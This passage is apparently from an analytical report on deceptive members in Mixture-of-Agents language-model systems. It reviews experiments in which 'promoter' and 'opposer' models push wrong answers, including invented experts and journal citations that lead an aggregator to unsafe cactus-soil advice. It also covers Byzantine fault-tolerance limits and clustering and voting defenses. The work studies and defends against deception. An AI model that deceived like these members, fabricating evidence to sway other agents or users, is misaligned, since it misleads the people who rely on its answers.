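Two more measures track changes in individual answers. The recovery rate is the share of questions the aggregator got wrong without references but right with them. The deception corruption rate is defined as the share of right answers that turned wrong, but the published figures don't fit that definition. With an 8B aggregator and six opposers, the rate was 52.2%. That would leave about 47% of the answers right, but accuracy was 4.4%. The figures make sense only if the rate excludes answers that changed to a wrong option no model had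 promoted.

The DSR is also hard to compare between runs, so accuracy is the safer measure. With six opposers, the 70B and 405B aggregators were almost equally inaccurate, but the DSR was 88.8% for one and 50.2% for the other, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

### From 92.8% to 44.3%

In the best-known result, the aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, answered 37.9% of questions correctly without references and 92.8% with six truthful members. When one of the three second-layer members was an opposer, accuracy fell to 44.3%. The aggregator chose the opposer's option on 49.6% of the questions, even though the other two explanations came from members that had the right answer.

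The paper gives this drop as 48.5 points in the abstract and 53 in the introduction. The two figures probably use different runs of the all-truthful system, since the appendix lists its accuracy as 97.2% instead of 92.8%.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic present this as the most severe case they observed, and it depends on several conditions. Each member of a layer had a different part of the passage, the aggregator was fairly easy to mislead, and the opposer was in the last layer before the aggregator and didn't receive the first layer's references. Their published code, *Robust Mixture-of-Agents*, uses the split passage and the Mixtral aggregator as the default settings for the reading test.

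The table shows accuracy for one deceptive member in the second layer under milder conditions as well.

| Passage | Aggregator | Deceptive member reads references | All truthful | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Llama 405B | Yes | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Full | Llama 70B | Yes | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Full | Llama 8B | Yes | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Split | Llama 70B | Yes | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
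| Split | Mixtral | Yes | 97.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| Split | Llama 70B | No | 97.2% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| Split | Mixtral | No | 92.8% or 97.2% | 70.2% | 44.3% |

With the full passage and a 70B aggregator, one opposer lowered the score by 9.6 points and one promoter lowered it by a single point, which is within the margin of error. In the opposer's case, splitting the passage lowered the score by another 7.6 points, withholding the references by 11.7 more, and replacing Llama with Mixtral by a further 24.2. These shares depend on the order of the changes. Replacing Llama with Mixtral lowered the score by only 11.5 points when the opposer could still read the references. The opposer's 9.6-point effect in the mildest 70B case is less than a fifth of the full drop from 97.4% to 44.3%, so the full drop is a poor estimate of what one deceptive member does in general.

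### What splitting the passage changes

Wolf and colleagues split the passage so that the members would depend on one another, as they might if each had access to different documents. The all-truthful system performed almost as well as before, and the team concluded that an MoA can collect the relevant facts from scattered parts of a text. That conclusion is doubtful, because the truthful members had the right answer and could guide the aggregator to it without those facts.

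In one of the paper's examples, the question is which word doesn't describe a character called Broderick: manipulative, patient, intelligent or selfish. The right answer is "selfish". All three first-layer members reported that they couldn't find Broderick in their text, but one of them, WizardLM, still answered "selfish", which it almost certainly got from the label. It argued that this word was the least likely to fit a character who wasn't there.

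In the second layer, WizardLM again chose "selfish". Llama wrote that Broderick's sales methods could be seen as manipulative, but drew no conclusion. The opposer argued that Broderick wasn't manipulative because he was open about his aims, but ended by calling "selfish" the less accurate word, which supports the right answer. The aggregator chose "manipulative" anyway. An opposer can therefore succeed with a muddled argument, at least on a question phrased in the negative.

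Splitting the passage made deceptive members more effective. With a 70B aggregator and members that read references, splitting it lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 27.2% when there were three opposers, and from 61.6% to 48.0% when there were four promoters. A truthful member with only a fragment can name the right option but may have no evidence to quote, so its explanation is weaker. An opposer loses less because it can make things up. This reasoning fits the Broderick case, but the study didn't test it separately.

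### More deceptive members and larger aggregators

The next table gives accuracy with the full passage as the number of deceptive members rises. The numbers in brackets are the counts of deceptive members in the first and second layers.

| Deceptive members | 8B, promoters | 8B, opposers | 70B, promoters | 70B, opposers | 405B, promoters | 405B, opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
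| 1 (0 + 1) | 92.4% | 71.8% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| 3 (2 + 1) | 68.2% | 23.0% | 78.6% | 39.2% | 83.8% | 43.0% |
| 4 (2 + 2) | 39.9% | 12.7% | 61.6% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 34.3% |
| 6 (3 + 3) | 21.6% | 4.4% | 27.2% | 8.2% | 27.7% | 8.4% |

Opposers did more harm than promoters in every row. With three opposers, all the aggregators did worse than the 32.7%, 46.2% and 45.9% they had scored without references. Hou and colleagues found a milder effect: their misled model still did better with a deceptive assistant than with none, perhaps because the assistant also passed on true details from the passage.

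A larger aggregator helped against a single opposer. The loss was 26.4 points with the 8B model, 9.6 with the 70B and 7.2 with the 405B. Most of the benefit came from moving from 8B to 70B, and chance could explain much of the difference between the last two figures. With six opposers, size hardly mattered, since none of the text the aggregator received was honest.

Both the number of deceptive members and their position change from row to row. Going from one deceptive member to three adds two to the first layer, and their position matters a great deal.

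### Why bad references in the first layer did more harm

To isolate the effect of position, Wolf and colleagues kept the number of deceptive members at three and varied where they were placed. The aggregator was Llama 70B, and every other model had the full passage. They then repeated most of the runs without giving references to the deceptive members in the second layer.

| Position of the three | Promoters, reading references | Opposers, reading references | Promoters, no references | Opposers, no references |
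|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Two in the first, one in the second | 78.6% | 39.2% | 75.8% | 39.0% |
| One in the first, two in the second | 78.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% | 34.8% |
| All in the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% | 32.0% | 9.0% |

In the runs with references, opposers did more damage in the first layer than in the second, even though the aggregator reads the second layer directly. Accuracy was 23.2% with three opposers in the first layer and 64.2% with three in the second.

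Wolf and colleagues explain this by propagation. When all the opposers are in the second layer, they first read three truthful explanations and repeat some of that material, which makes their own texts less misleading. The runs without references support this explanation. With nothing truthful to read, the same three opposers reduced accuracy to 9.0%, and the second layer became the most dangerous position.

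References had an even larger effect for promoters. When all three second-layer members had a wrong answer labelled as correct, the aggregator still picked the right answer 87.2% of the time if those members had read truthful references, and 32.0% if they hadn't.

When all three opposers were in the first layer, accuracy was 23.2%, half of what the aggregator scored with no references. This result is harder to explain, because every text that reached the aggregator came from a truthful member that had the passage and the right answer. These members should have been able to recognize the opposers' arguments as wrong and drop them.

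The prompts in the paper's appendix may explain this. A truthful second-layer member receives the passage and the right answer, but its instructions also tell it to consider the other assistants' explanations, without warning that these may be false, and to avoid stating the answer directly. A member that does all this might discuss the opposers' points at length and only hint at its own conclusion, leaving the aggregator with a detailed case for the wrong option and a vague one for the right option. The members may instead have argued for a wrong option themselves, because three references all rejected the answer marked as correct.

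Neither explanation has direct support, because the paper contains no example of a truthful second-layer member that read deceptive references and no count of how many such members switched to the deceptive answer. This would be fairly easy to check, since the published code can save every reference and includes an app for reading them.

Second-layer members seem to follow the references they read more than what their own prompt labels as correct, so deceptive members do better with truthful references and truthful members do worse with deceptive ones. If this holds in other systems, a middle layer of honest models offers less protection than one would hope.

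Changing the instructions did little to reduce the influence of references. Wolf and colleagues told second-layer promoters to ignore the other explanations or treat them critically, and moved the references earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 87% under the original prompt, a difference within the margin of error for the 100 questions used. Only withholding the references made the promoters much more harmful. The team didn't give truthful members the same warning, but the result is a reason to doubt that asking them to read critically would protect them.

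### Invented evidence on open questions

AlpacaEval is closer to ordinary use. The aggregator could draw on its own knowledge, members stated their answers openly, and the honest ones used the original MoA instructions, including the warning about biased or incorrect information. The deceptive members, all in the second layer, had to persuade the reader that the first layer's answers were wrong. They could invent research and experts to do it.

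In the main test, the aggregator was Llama 70B, and Llama 405B was one member of the second layer. The length-controlled win rate was 49.2% when the 405B model was honest and 37.9% when it was deceptive. The aggregator alone scores 38.1% on the official leaderboard, so one deceptive member out of seven cancelled the whole gain from using an MoA.

The paper describes this score as below the baseline, but the difference of 0.2 points is well within the standard error of about 1.5. The result also depends on the correction for length. Without it, the aggregator's win rate was 39.1% alone, 60.2% in the honest MoA and 48.1% with the deceptive member, so the system kept 9 points of its 21-point gain.

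A weaker deceptive member did less damage. These are the scores with Mixtral in the place of Llama 405B, as members of the second layer became deceptive one after another:

| Deceptive members in the second layer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 60.2% |
| One | 43.8% | 54.1% |
| Two | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Three | 24.7% | 31.2% |

Canceling the gain took two deceptive members here. Adding a third did the most harm, probably because it replaced the last honest text the aggregator could use.

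Wolf and colleagues conclude that larger deceptive members are more dangerous, but only one of their three models clearly supports this. Making Llama 405B deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points. Making Llama 8B deceptive lowered it by 7.0 points, more than the 4.5 for the much larger Mixtral, though that difference could be chance. The models also come from different families, so size may matter less than how well a particular model follows an instruction to persuade. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more reliable than GPT-3.5 at following an instruction to make errors.

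A larger aggregator didn't offer much protection on this test either. With Mixtral as the deceptive member, the score fell by 6.2 points with an 8B aggregator and by 4.5 with either a 70B or a 405B one. Larger aggregators did write better replies, with or without deception.

Two of the published replies show effects of deception that the win rates don't capture. In one, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. The first layer and two second-layer members all recommended a mix that drains well. The deceptive member called this a misconception and claimed that cacti prefer clay and silt, citing an invented expert and invented journal articles. The aggregator then told the user that the matter was debated, repeated the claim as recent research, and suggested a compromise that could include soil rich in clay and silt, in which a cactus could easily rot.

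In the other case, a user had 12 eggs, dropped two and ate five. The deceptive member cited an invented mathematician and answered 5.8. The aggregator worked through the subtraction and got five, but it also mentioned an invented study on how much of a dropped egg survives.

The aggregator could check the answer about the eggs by calculation, but for the cactus it had to weigh invented citations against what it had learned in training and what the other members wrote. The instruction to synthesize the responses may have encouraged it to compromise between the conflicting claims, which works poorly when one of them is false.

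### Deception or lost help

When a truthful member becomes deceptive, the system loses a good text and gains a bad one. To separate the two effects, Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive member's text and gave the aggregator only the other two. They used the harshest version of the reading test, with a split passage and a deceptive member that received no references.

| Aggregator | Deceptive member | Accuracy with its text | Accuracy without its text | Gain in points |
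|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Promoter | 82.6% | 97.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 70B | Opposer | 68.5% | 94.0% | 25.5 |
| Mixtral | Promoter | 70.2% | 96.4% | 26.2 |
| Mixtral | Opposer | 44.3% | 89.4% | 45.1 |

In the headline case, the all-truthful system scored 92.8%, so losing one truthful text lowered the score by only 3.4 points, and reading the opposer's text lowered it by another 45.1. Nearly all of the damage came from deception, which is a good reason to look for ways to remove a bad text. Most of the defenses in the same paper try to do this.

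However, the design makes losing a member's help look relatively harmless. Each remaining member knew the right answer, so the aggregator didn't need the missing part of the passage. If three members each held documents that the others couldn't see and nobody knew the answer in advance, removing one might remove the only evidence. The balance between the two effects could then be very different.

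The table also shows how much results varied between runs. Removing the promoter and removing the opposer leave the same truthful members, so the two scores for each aggregator should be nearly equal, but they differ by 3.8 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mixtral. Those differences are larger than chance should produce with 500 questions, and the paper does not explain them. Gaps of 15 to 45 points are too large to be explained by this variation, but gaps of a few points elsewhere in the study may not mean much.

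Wolf and colleagues didn't run the removal test on AlpacaEval, but they found that replacing an honest Llama 8B with an honest Llama 405B raised the win rate by only 2.6 points. An honest 405B therefore seems to add little that the rest of the system lacks, so its misleading text probably caused most of the 11.3-point drop when it became deceptive.

### What carries over to newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites the single-deceiver result as related work but doesn't repeat the test. All the members and aggregators in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are a weak guide to a panel of current models.

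The underlying problem seems to persist. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* describes a chain of models answering two-option questions about short fictional passages. One model misleads a worker, which then reports to an aggregator that can't see the passage. Five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave no wrong answers when the worker was honest. When the worker was misled, they were wrong 94.7% to 98.0% of the time. When they also received the passage, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still misled.

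That test is harsher than Wolf and colleagues' in one way, because the aggregator had only one report and no honest text to compare it with. The setup resembles an MoA in which every member is deceptive. It shows that a more capable aggregator can't make up for missing evidence, but not how a current model would choose between one false explanation and two true ones.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to expect better resistance. Thirteen models first answered a question correctly from a source, which was then removed before another model asserted the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Wolf and colleagues' aggregators, switched in all 180 cases, but it also switched in 105 when nothing contradicted it. Mistral-Large-3 switched in 132, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the other model posed as an expert, GPT-5.5 switched in 20. So some newer models are much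 less likely to abandon an answer they have worked out themselves. This result may not apply to an aggregator that reads the references before working out its own answer.

When the source was still visible, the strongest attack failed completely against 12 of the 13 models, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is the clearest limit on the QuALITY results. An aggregator that can read the passage would probably lose far less accuracy than one that has to rely on its members, and many real systems could give it that access.

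However, the aggregator itself needs access to the source documents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 5 searched a set of files that contained several forged documents and accepted their false claim in one of 180 trials. When Opus could only read reports from Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, it accepted the claim in 75 of 180. Opus noticed the forgery's missing record number every time it read the files, but Haiku reported the problem in only 96 trials. Opus made no errors when it received reports from a second copy of itself. A panel whose cheap members read for an expensive aggregator has the same weakness, even if none of the members is deceptive.

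A deceptive member's effect also depends on the kind of question. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that, in most layouts, seven-member networks kept their consensus on school arithmetic with as many as six malicious members. The members exchanged answers with each other instead of passing them to one aggregator, and each could work out the answer itself, as the aggregator did in the egg problem. Arithmetic is therefore a poor test for cases where members hold facts that nobody else can check.

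If a commercial panel searches the web, a false page that all its members find could do more harm than one deceptive member. *From Local Errors to System Failures* compared an error in one agent's input with the same kind of error in material that all the agents read, on questions that require facts from several documents. The shared error lowered accuracy more in every combination of model and workflow tested.

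The deceptive members in Wolf and colleagues' study were fairly crude. They followed one fixed instruction and couldn't practice on a copy of the system. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) report in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* that answers refined through trial and error can defeat existing ways of combining responses, and in some settings do so every time. A determined attacker could therefore do more damage to the same system than Wolf and colleagues measured, but giving the aggregator access to the evidence would probably reduce the damage.

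## How many bad members a system can tolerate

A developer who combines models from several suppliers would like to know how many of the models can be bad before the reply becomes unreliable. Wolf and colleagues measured the damage bad models did in particular arrangements, but their tests don't give a limit. Computer scientists worked out exact limits for other kinds of system decades ago, and several recent papers try to apply those limits to groups of language models.

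### Generals and traitors

The best-known limit comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper's story, Byzantine generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan, but they communicate only by messenger and some may be traitors. A traitor can send anything, including different messages to different generals. Components that behave this way are therefore called Byzantine.

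Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant must obey if the commander is loyal, and since he can't tell the two cases apart, he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat if the commander told him to, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

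A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he heard, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two true orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. A group of equals with f bad members therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members in total.

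Voting needs fewer members if everyone can trust the counter. Each member sends one answer to one place, so no member can tell different members different things. If all the honest members give the same right answer, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f bad ones, because the f + 1 honest members form a majority (the honest-majority assumption).

| Bad members (f) | Vote with a trusted counter (2f + 1) | Agreement among equals (3f + 1) |
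|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

A group of seven can therefore tolerate three bad members with a trusted counter and two without one.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses 2f + 1 for majority voting among models, but for a different reason. It treats a model's errors as crash faults, in which a component simply stops. That is a poor comparison because a mistaken model, unlike a crashed computer, still sends a wrong answer that counts as a vote. 2f + 1 is enough because the vote counter is trusted, and it would still be enough if the bad models lied deliberately.

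### Where the counting breaks down

An MoA looks more like a vote than like the generals' problem, since all the texts end up with one aggregator. But the 2f + 1 rule assumes that every honest member is right. Suppose three members vote and one always backs a wrong answer. The vote is right only if both honest members are. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, that happens on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions, compared with 89.6% for three honest members. Even if the two honest members always failed on the same questions, the vote would be right 80% of the time, no better than a single honest member. With five members and one liar, at least three of the four honest members must be right. If they err independently, that happens 81.9% of the time, which is only slightly better than one honest member alone.

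A count also requires answers that a program can compare. Schneider's tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes how ordinary fault-tolerant services get such answers by replication. Identical copies of a program process the same requests in the same order, so honest copies give the same output and a different output reveals a fault. This test doesn't work for language models, because two honest runs of the same model usually produce different texts.

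Members of an MoA also read one another's output, which can change what they write. Members of classical systems exchange messages too, but respond by a fixed rule. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested how much this matters by asking 15 honest copies of a small Llama model to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50, and adding bad members that pushed the group towards high or low numbers. By the 3f + 1 rule, 15 honest members should tolerate seven bad ones. In series of only ten runs, at three temperatures, the group agreed 70% to 90% of the time with no bad members, but 0% to 80% of the time with two.

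Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of code that sorted the numbers and removed the f lowest and f highest before the models read them. With this filter, the group agreed in 90% to 100% of runs. It worked even beyond the classical limit, probably because the bad members chose extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Within that limit, a suitable rule is guaranteed to exist, but a language model with a prompt doesn't necessarily follow one.

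The filter doesn't work in an MoA, because essays can't be sorted from lowest to highest. The task was also easier than answering a real question, since any number was acceptable as long as everyone chose it.

Even honest groups can fail at this task. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, only 41.6% of runs without a bad member ended in valid agreement. Merely mentioning that bad members might exist lowered the rate for Qwen3-14B from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time, and bad members mainly made this more common. An MoA has a fixed number of layers, so a bad member can't stop it from answering, but the answer can be wrong without any sign of disagreement.

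### Counting in a 3-3-1

The limits are easiest to apply to a 3-3-1 system if we idealize its members by assuming that every honest model in the first layer gives the right answer, every honest model in later layers returns the majority answer among those it reads, and all the bad members give the same wrong answer.

| Bad members | What happens | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first layer | Each second-layer model reads two right answers out of three | Right |
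| One in the second layer | The aggregator reads two right answers out of three | Right |
| One in each of these layers | Right answers lead by two to one at both steps | Right |
| Two in the first layer | Honest second-layer models pass on the wrong majority | Wrong |
| Two in the second layer | The aggregator reads two wrong answers out of three | Wrong |
| The aggregator | It ignores whatever it reads | Wrong |

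Two bad members can occupy 21 different pairs of places, and the system survives only the nine pairs with one in each of the first two layers. Three bad members always defeat it. If the developer can trust the aggregator, the system is guaranteed to survive one bad member. Otherwise, it is not guaranteed to survive any. Seven equal members, by comparison, could tolerate two. A 6-6-1 system with a trusted aggregator is guaranteed to survive only two, because three in the same layer could produce a tie.

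Real members can do better or worse than this ideal. An honest model in the second layer may know the answer and reject a wrong majority, but it may also give in to a persuasive minority. An honest majority in the second layer therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. Wolf and colleagues' system fell to 44.3% accuracy in the worst case with one opposer in that layer, and to 23.2% with three in the first layer and none in the second.

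The aggregator is a single point of failure no matter how many proposers there are. For networks in which not every member is linked to every other, Anand and Pappas state the classical condition for tolerating bad members as B < κ/2, where B is the number of bad members and κ is the smallest number of members whose removal would disconnect the network. In an MoA, removing the aggregator alone cuts the user off from every other member. If the user counts as part of the network, κ is therefore 1 and the system can tolerate no bad members.

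Running three aggregators wouldn't solve this by itself. They would write three different replies, and someone would have to choose or merge them.

### Six malicious members out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) reports results that seem to exceed all these limits. The team connected seven members in several layouts, such as a chain, a star and a complete network, and made six of the seven malicious. The groups still answered 70% to 90% of the arithmetic questions correctly. The team concluded that language models are more skeptical of false messages than traditional agents, and that groups of them can often tolerate more bad members than the classical limit allows.

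But the six "malicious" members were weak rather than deceptive. They were all GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than the one honest member, GPT-4o-mini. The prompts in the paper's appendix call for a helpful, step-by-step solution and contain no instruction to deceive.

The six members other than GPT-4o-mini were also right quite often. Before the members exchanged answers, the seven had an average accuracy of 62.9% to 71.4%. Even if GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes, the other six must have averaged at least 57% to 67%. A majority may often have had the right answer before any discussion.

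The comparison with traditional agents has the same problem. These agents were seven nodes with preset answers, and two or three of them were malicious. Their average accuracy at the start was 57.1% to 71.4%, similar to that of the language models, but their groups did better, giving the right result every time. The results therefore compare six models that were often right with two or three nodes that were always wrong.

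Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones often didn't. The second task used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. The groups got 10% to 90% of these right, depending on the layout.

Each member could also work out the arithmetic alone, so an honest member could have ignored every message. Being able to work alone is useful, but it isn't the same as tolerating bad members. The classical limit applies to members that, like the loyal generals, have only the messages to rely on, so the experiment doesn't break it.

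The team also proposed a method called CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident members. In its best version, a small classifier reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether its answer is right. This was a harder test, because only one of the seven members started with the right answer, and the method selected that answer every time. However, the members often didn't agree on it. In a star with a malicious member at the center, an average of two out of seven ended with the right answer, and in a chain three did. The perfect score counts only the final answer, which a confidence rule selected, so the system still relied on a trusted step. The classifier was about 85% accurate on a larger set of arithmetic questions, so the method would probably not stay perfect beyond these ten questions.

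CP-WBFT did badly in Lee and colleagues' test with an adversary that always claimed to be certain. It did even worse on the AIME 2025 problems. The strong honest members started at 74% to 78% accuracy, but in two of the three layouts tested, every member ended with the wrong answer to every problem.

### Letting the reader do the scoring

In Lee and colleagues' own method, from May 2026, each member scores its own answer and its neighbors' answers between 0 and 1 instead of using reported confidence. It then drops up to F of the neighbors' answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and rewrites its answer using the rest. The members repeat this for six rounds.

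The method assumes that no reliable member has more than F unreliable neighbors, whether weak or deceptive. The total number of unreliable members can therefore be higher than F in a large network with few links. The links must also be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group must contain a member with F + 1 or more neighbors outside it. Since each member drops at most F neighbors, filtering can't break the network into isolated groups.

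A complete network meets this condition with 2F + 1 members, fewer than the classical 3F + 1, because the method guarantees less. It guarantees only that every answer a reliable member keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score the member gives to any reliable member's answer. The members may still disagree, and a reliable member will keep a false argument if it gives that argument a high score.

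The main tests used the same mix of four strong members, two weak ones and one adversary, with F set to 3. On 100 competition problems in a complete network, the majority answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 43% for CP-WBFT. The strong members' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%, while the weak members' rose from 26% to 34%.

A harder test used four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries on HMMT 2025 problems. The honest members' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with the new method and to 10% with CP-WBFT. Even with the new method, the honest members would have done better without any messages.

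The adversary was fairly easy to spot because it sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. A member that wrote plausible but wrong solutions would be a better test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and that the method depends on members' ability to judge answers. With seven members and six rounds, the method also takes 91 model calls, compared with seven for a 3-3-1 system.

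*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that uses separate models to answer questions and to score the answers. Workers answer without seeing one another's answers. Evaluators then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency and whether it contains invented facts. The system assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

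DecentLLMs combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators give 80, 85, 90, 0 and 0, the average is 51 but the median is 80, so the two hostile scores have limited effect.

This design removes the single point of failure. Every evaluator receives all the scores and applies the same formula, so honest evaluators select the same answer. The user can then accept the answer that most evaluators return. This majority vote works because DecentLLMs returns one worker's answer unchanged. If each evaluator wrote its own synthesis, the user would again have several different texts.

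On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which members vote on a leader's answer. But Jo and Park assumed the vote would accept an answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list, rather than running the voting methods in full. The evaluators also included much stronger models than the workers, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper doesn't report how many of the questions those models would have answered correctly on their own.

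Jo and Park tested how many bad evaluators DecentLLMs could tolerate, using one question, ten workers and eight honest evaluators. One worker was bad, and they added as many as seven bad evaluators, which gave that worker 100 points and every honest worker zero. DecentLLMs still chose a right answer with six bad evaluators. With seven, it chose the bad worker's answer, although the eight honest evaluators were still in the majority.

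Jo and Park explain that seven bad evaluators exceed the limit of their method, but the published scores suggest that the formula also contributed to the failure. The eight honest evaluators gave the best honest answer between 66 and 100 points and the bad answer between 0 and 39. With the seven bad evaluators added, the ordinary median of the total scores would be 66 for the honest answer and 39 for the bad one, so the honest answer would still have won. Combining five criteria may have made the result more sensitive to disagreement among honest evaluators.

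That disagreement was large. Scores for one right answer ranged from 19 to 100 points, and a wrong answer from an honest worker ranked above two right ones. The bad worker's answer was easy to mark down because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. If it had been a carefully written falsehood, honest evaluators might have given it high scores, and fewer bad evaluators would have been enough to select it.

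### What a guarantee would have to assume

None of these methods guarantees anything about a merged text. A guarantee would need a rule for which claims the aggregator may include. If at most f references come from deceptive members, the simplest rule would be to keep a claim only if at least f + 1 references contain it. Every claim in the reply would then have at least one honest source.

That rule works only under demanding conditions. The system must recognize when two differently worded passages make the same claim. The honest sources must not have picked up the claim from a deceptive member in an earlier layer, so the rule is safest when applied to first-layer answers. Honest members sometimes make the same mistake, so the threshold would have to exceed f + 1 by the number of honest members that might repeat the same error. The aggregator must also follow the rule without adding claims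 of its own. If it handled each claim correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would handle all 20 claims in a 20-claim reply correctly only about 82% of the time.

The rule would also remove much of what makes merging useful. In the Venus example, two of the three proposers mention the heat-trapping atmosphere, so with f = 1 the aggregator could keep it. It would have to drop both the false claim about the clouds and the correct surface temperature, because only one proposer mentions each. If the developer lets the aggregator keep details from a single source, one deceptive member can add a false detail, and the aggregator would need knowledge or evidence from outside the references to tell it from a true one.

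## Defences that filter or outvote a bad member

A developer who knew which member was deceptive could delete its text. In the worst case that Wolf and colleagues measured, this raised accuracy from 44.3% to 89.4%. In practice the developer doesn't know, so a defense has to identify the deceptive text. The team proposed four defenses that do this without labeled examples. All four assume that most of the texts reaching the aggregator are honest, and three also assume that honest texts resemble each other more than they resemble a deceptive one.

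### Four defenses before the last merge

The defences work on the layer just before the aggregator, so in a 3-3-1 system they have three references to compare. Three of the defences compare them using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, placing texts with similar content close together. Wolf and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

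They then sorted the texts into two groups with k-means, a standard method for grouping points. It starts with two provisional centers. It assigns each text to the nearer center, then moves each center to the average position of its group. These two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, but this example uses one. Three texts are at positions 0, 2 and 9, and the two centers start at 0 and 2. The texts at 2 and 9 are both nearest to the center at 2, so that center moves to their average, 5.5. The text at 2 is now nearer to the center at 0, so it changes groups. The centers move to 1 and 9, and the groups stop changing, with the texts at 0 and 2 together and the text at 9 alone.

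| Defense | What it does | Aggregator calls with three references | With six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and Vote | Runs the aggregator on every possible selection of references and returns the most common answer | 7 | 63 |
| Dropout and Cluster | Produces the same answers, groups them, deletes the smaller group and has the aggregator merge the rest | 8 | 64 |
| Cluster and Filter | Groups the references, deletes the smaller group and has the aggregator merge the rest | 1 | 1 |
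| Cluster and Prompt | Groups the references, deletes nothing and tells the aggregator which group each one is in | 1 | 1 |

The dropout methods are inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated secret votes with drawing lots so that no powerful family could control the result. The version for language models tries every selection instead of drawing lots.

Dropout and Vote is expensive. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to select at least one of n references, so each extra reference roughly doubles the number of calls. The calls can run at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer, but the developer pays for all of them. Like any vote, the method also doesn't work for essays.

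### A vote over seven selections

Suppose the question about Venus is part of a quiz, and one option names the atmosphere while another blames the clouds. References A and B are honest, and D argues for the clouds. Dropout and Vote runs the aggregator seven times:

| What the aggregator reads | Selections | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest texts | A; B; A and B | Right |
| Only the deceptive text | D | Wrong |
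| Both kinds | A and D; B and D; A, B and D | Depends on which text persuades it |

The deceptive text is in four of the seven selections. With three right votes and one wrong vote settled, the system needs at least one more right vote from the three mixed selections. If D's argument succeeds in each of these with probability p, independently, then

P(right) = 1 − p³

Wolf and colleagues give this formula in their appendix. The condition printed just before it requires more than four right votes, but the formula is for four or more. In their worst case, the opposer succeeded about half the time, so p is about 0.5 and the formula gives an accuracy of 87.5%, but the measured accuracy was 61%.

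The formula overestimates the vote's accuracy for at least two reasons. The mixed selections all contain the same deceptive text, so an argument that misleads the aggregator once will probably do so again. If it always misled the aggregator in all three or in none, the vote would be right only 1 − p = 50% of the time. The honest selections aren't always right either, since even the two honest texts together gave only 89.4%. A mixed selection has to make up for each correct vote lost there.

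Adding more references doesn't solve the problem, because with n references, any one member appears in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ − 1 selections, which is always slightly more than half. A vote over single references would give D one vote out of three instead of up to four out of seven. But the aggregator could then never compare two texts, and the paper reports no test of this version.

### What the defenses recovered

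Wolf and colleagues tested all four defences on the split-passage version of the reading test. The table gives accuracy with one deceptive member in the second layer. The last column, from their removal test, shows accuracy when the deceptive member's text is always deleted.

| Aggregator and deceptive member | All honest | No defense | Dropout and Vote | Dropout and Cluster | Cluster and Filter | Cluster and Prompt | Deceptive text removed |
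|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, opposer | 92% | 44% | 61% | 80% | 82% | 55% | 89% |
| Mixtral, promoter | 97% | 70% | 85% | 94% | 94% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 70B, opposer | 95% | 69% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 94% |
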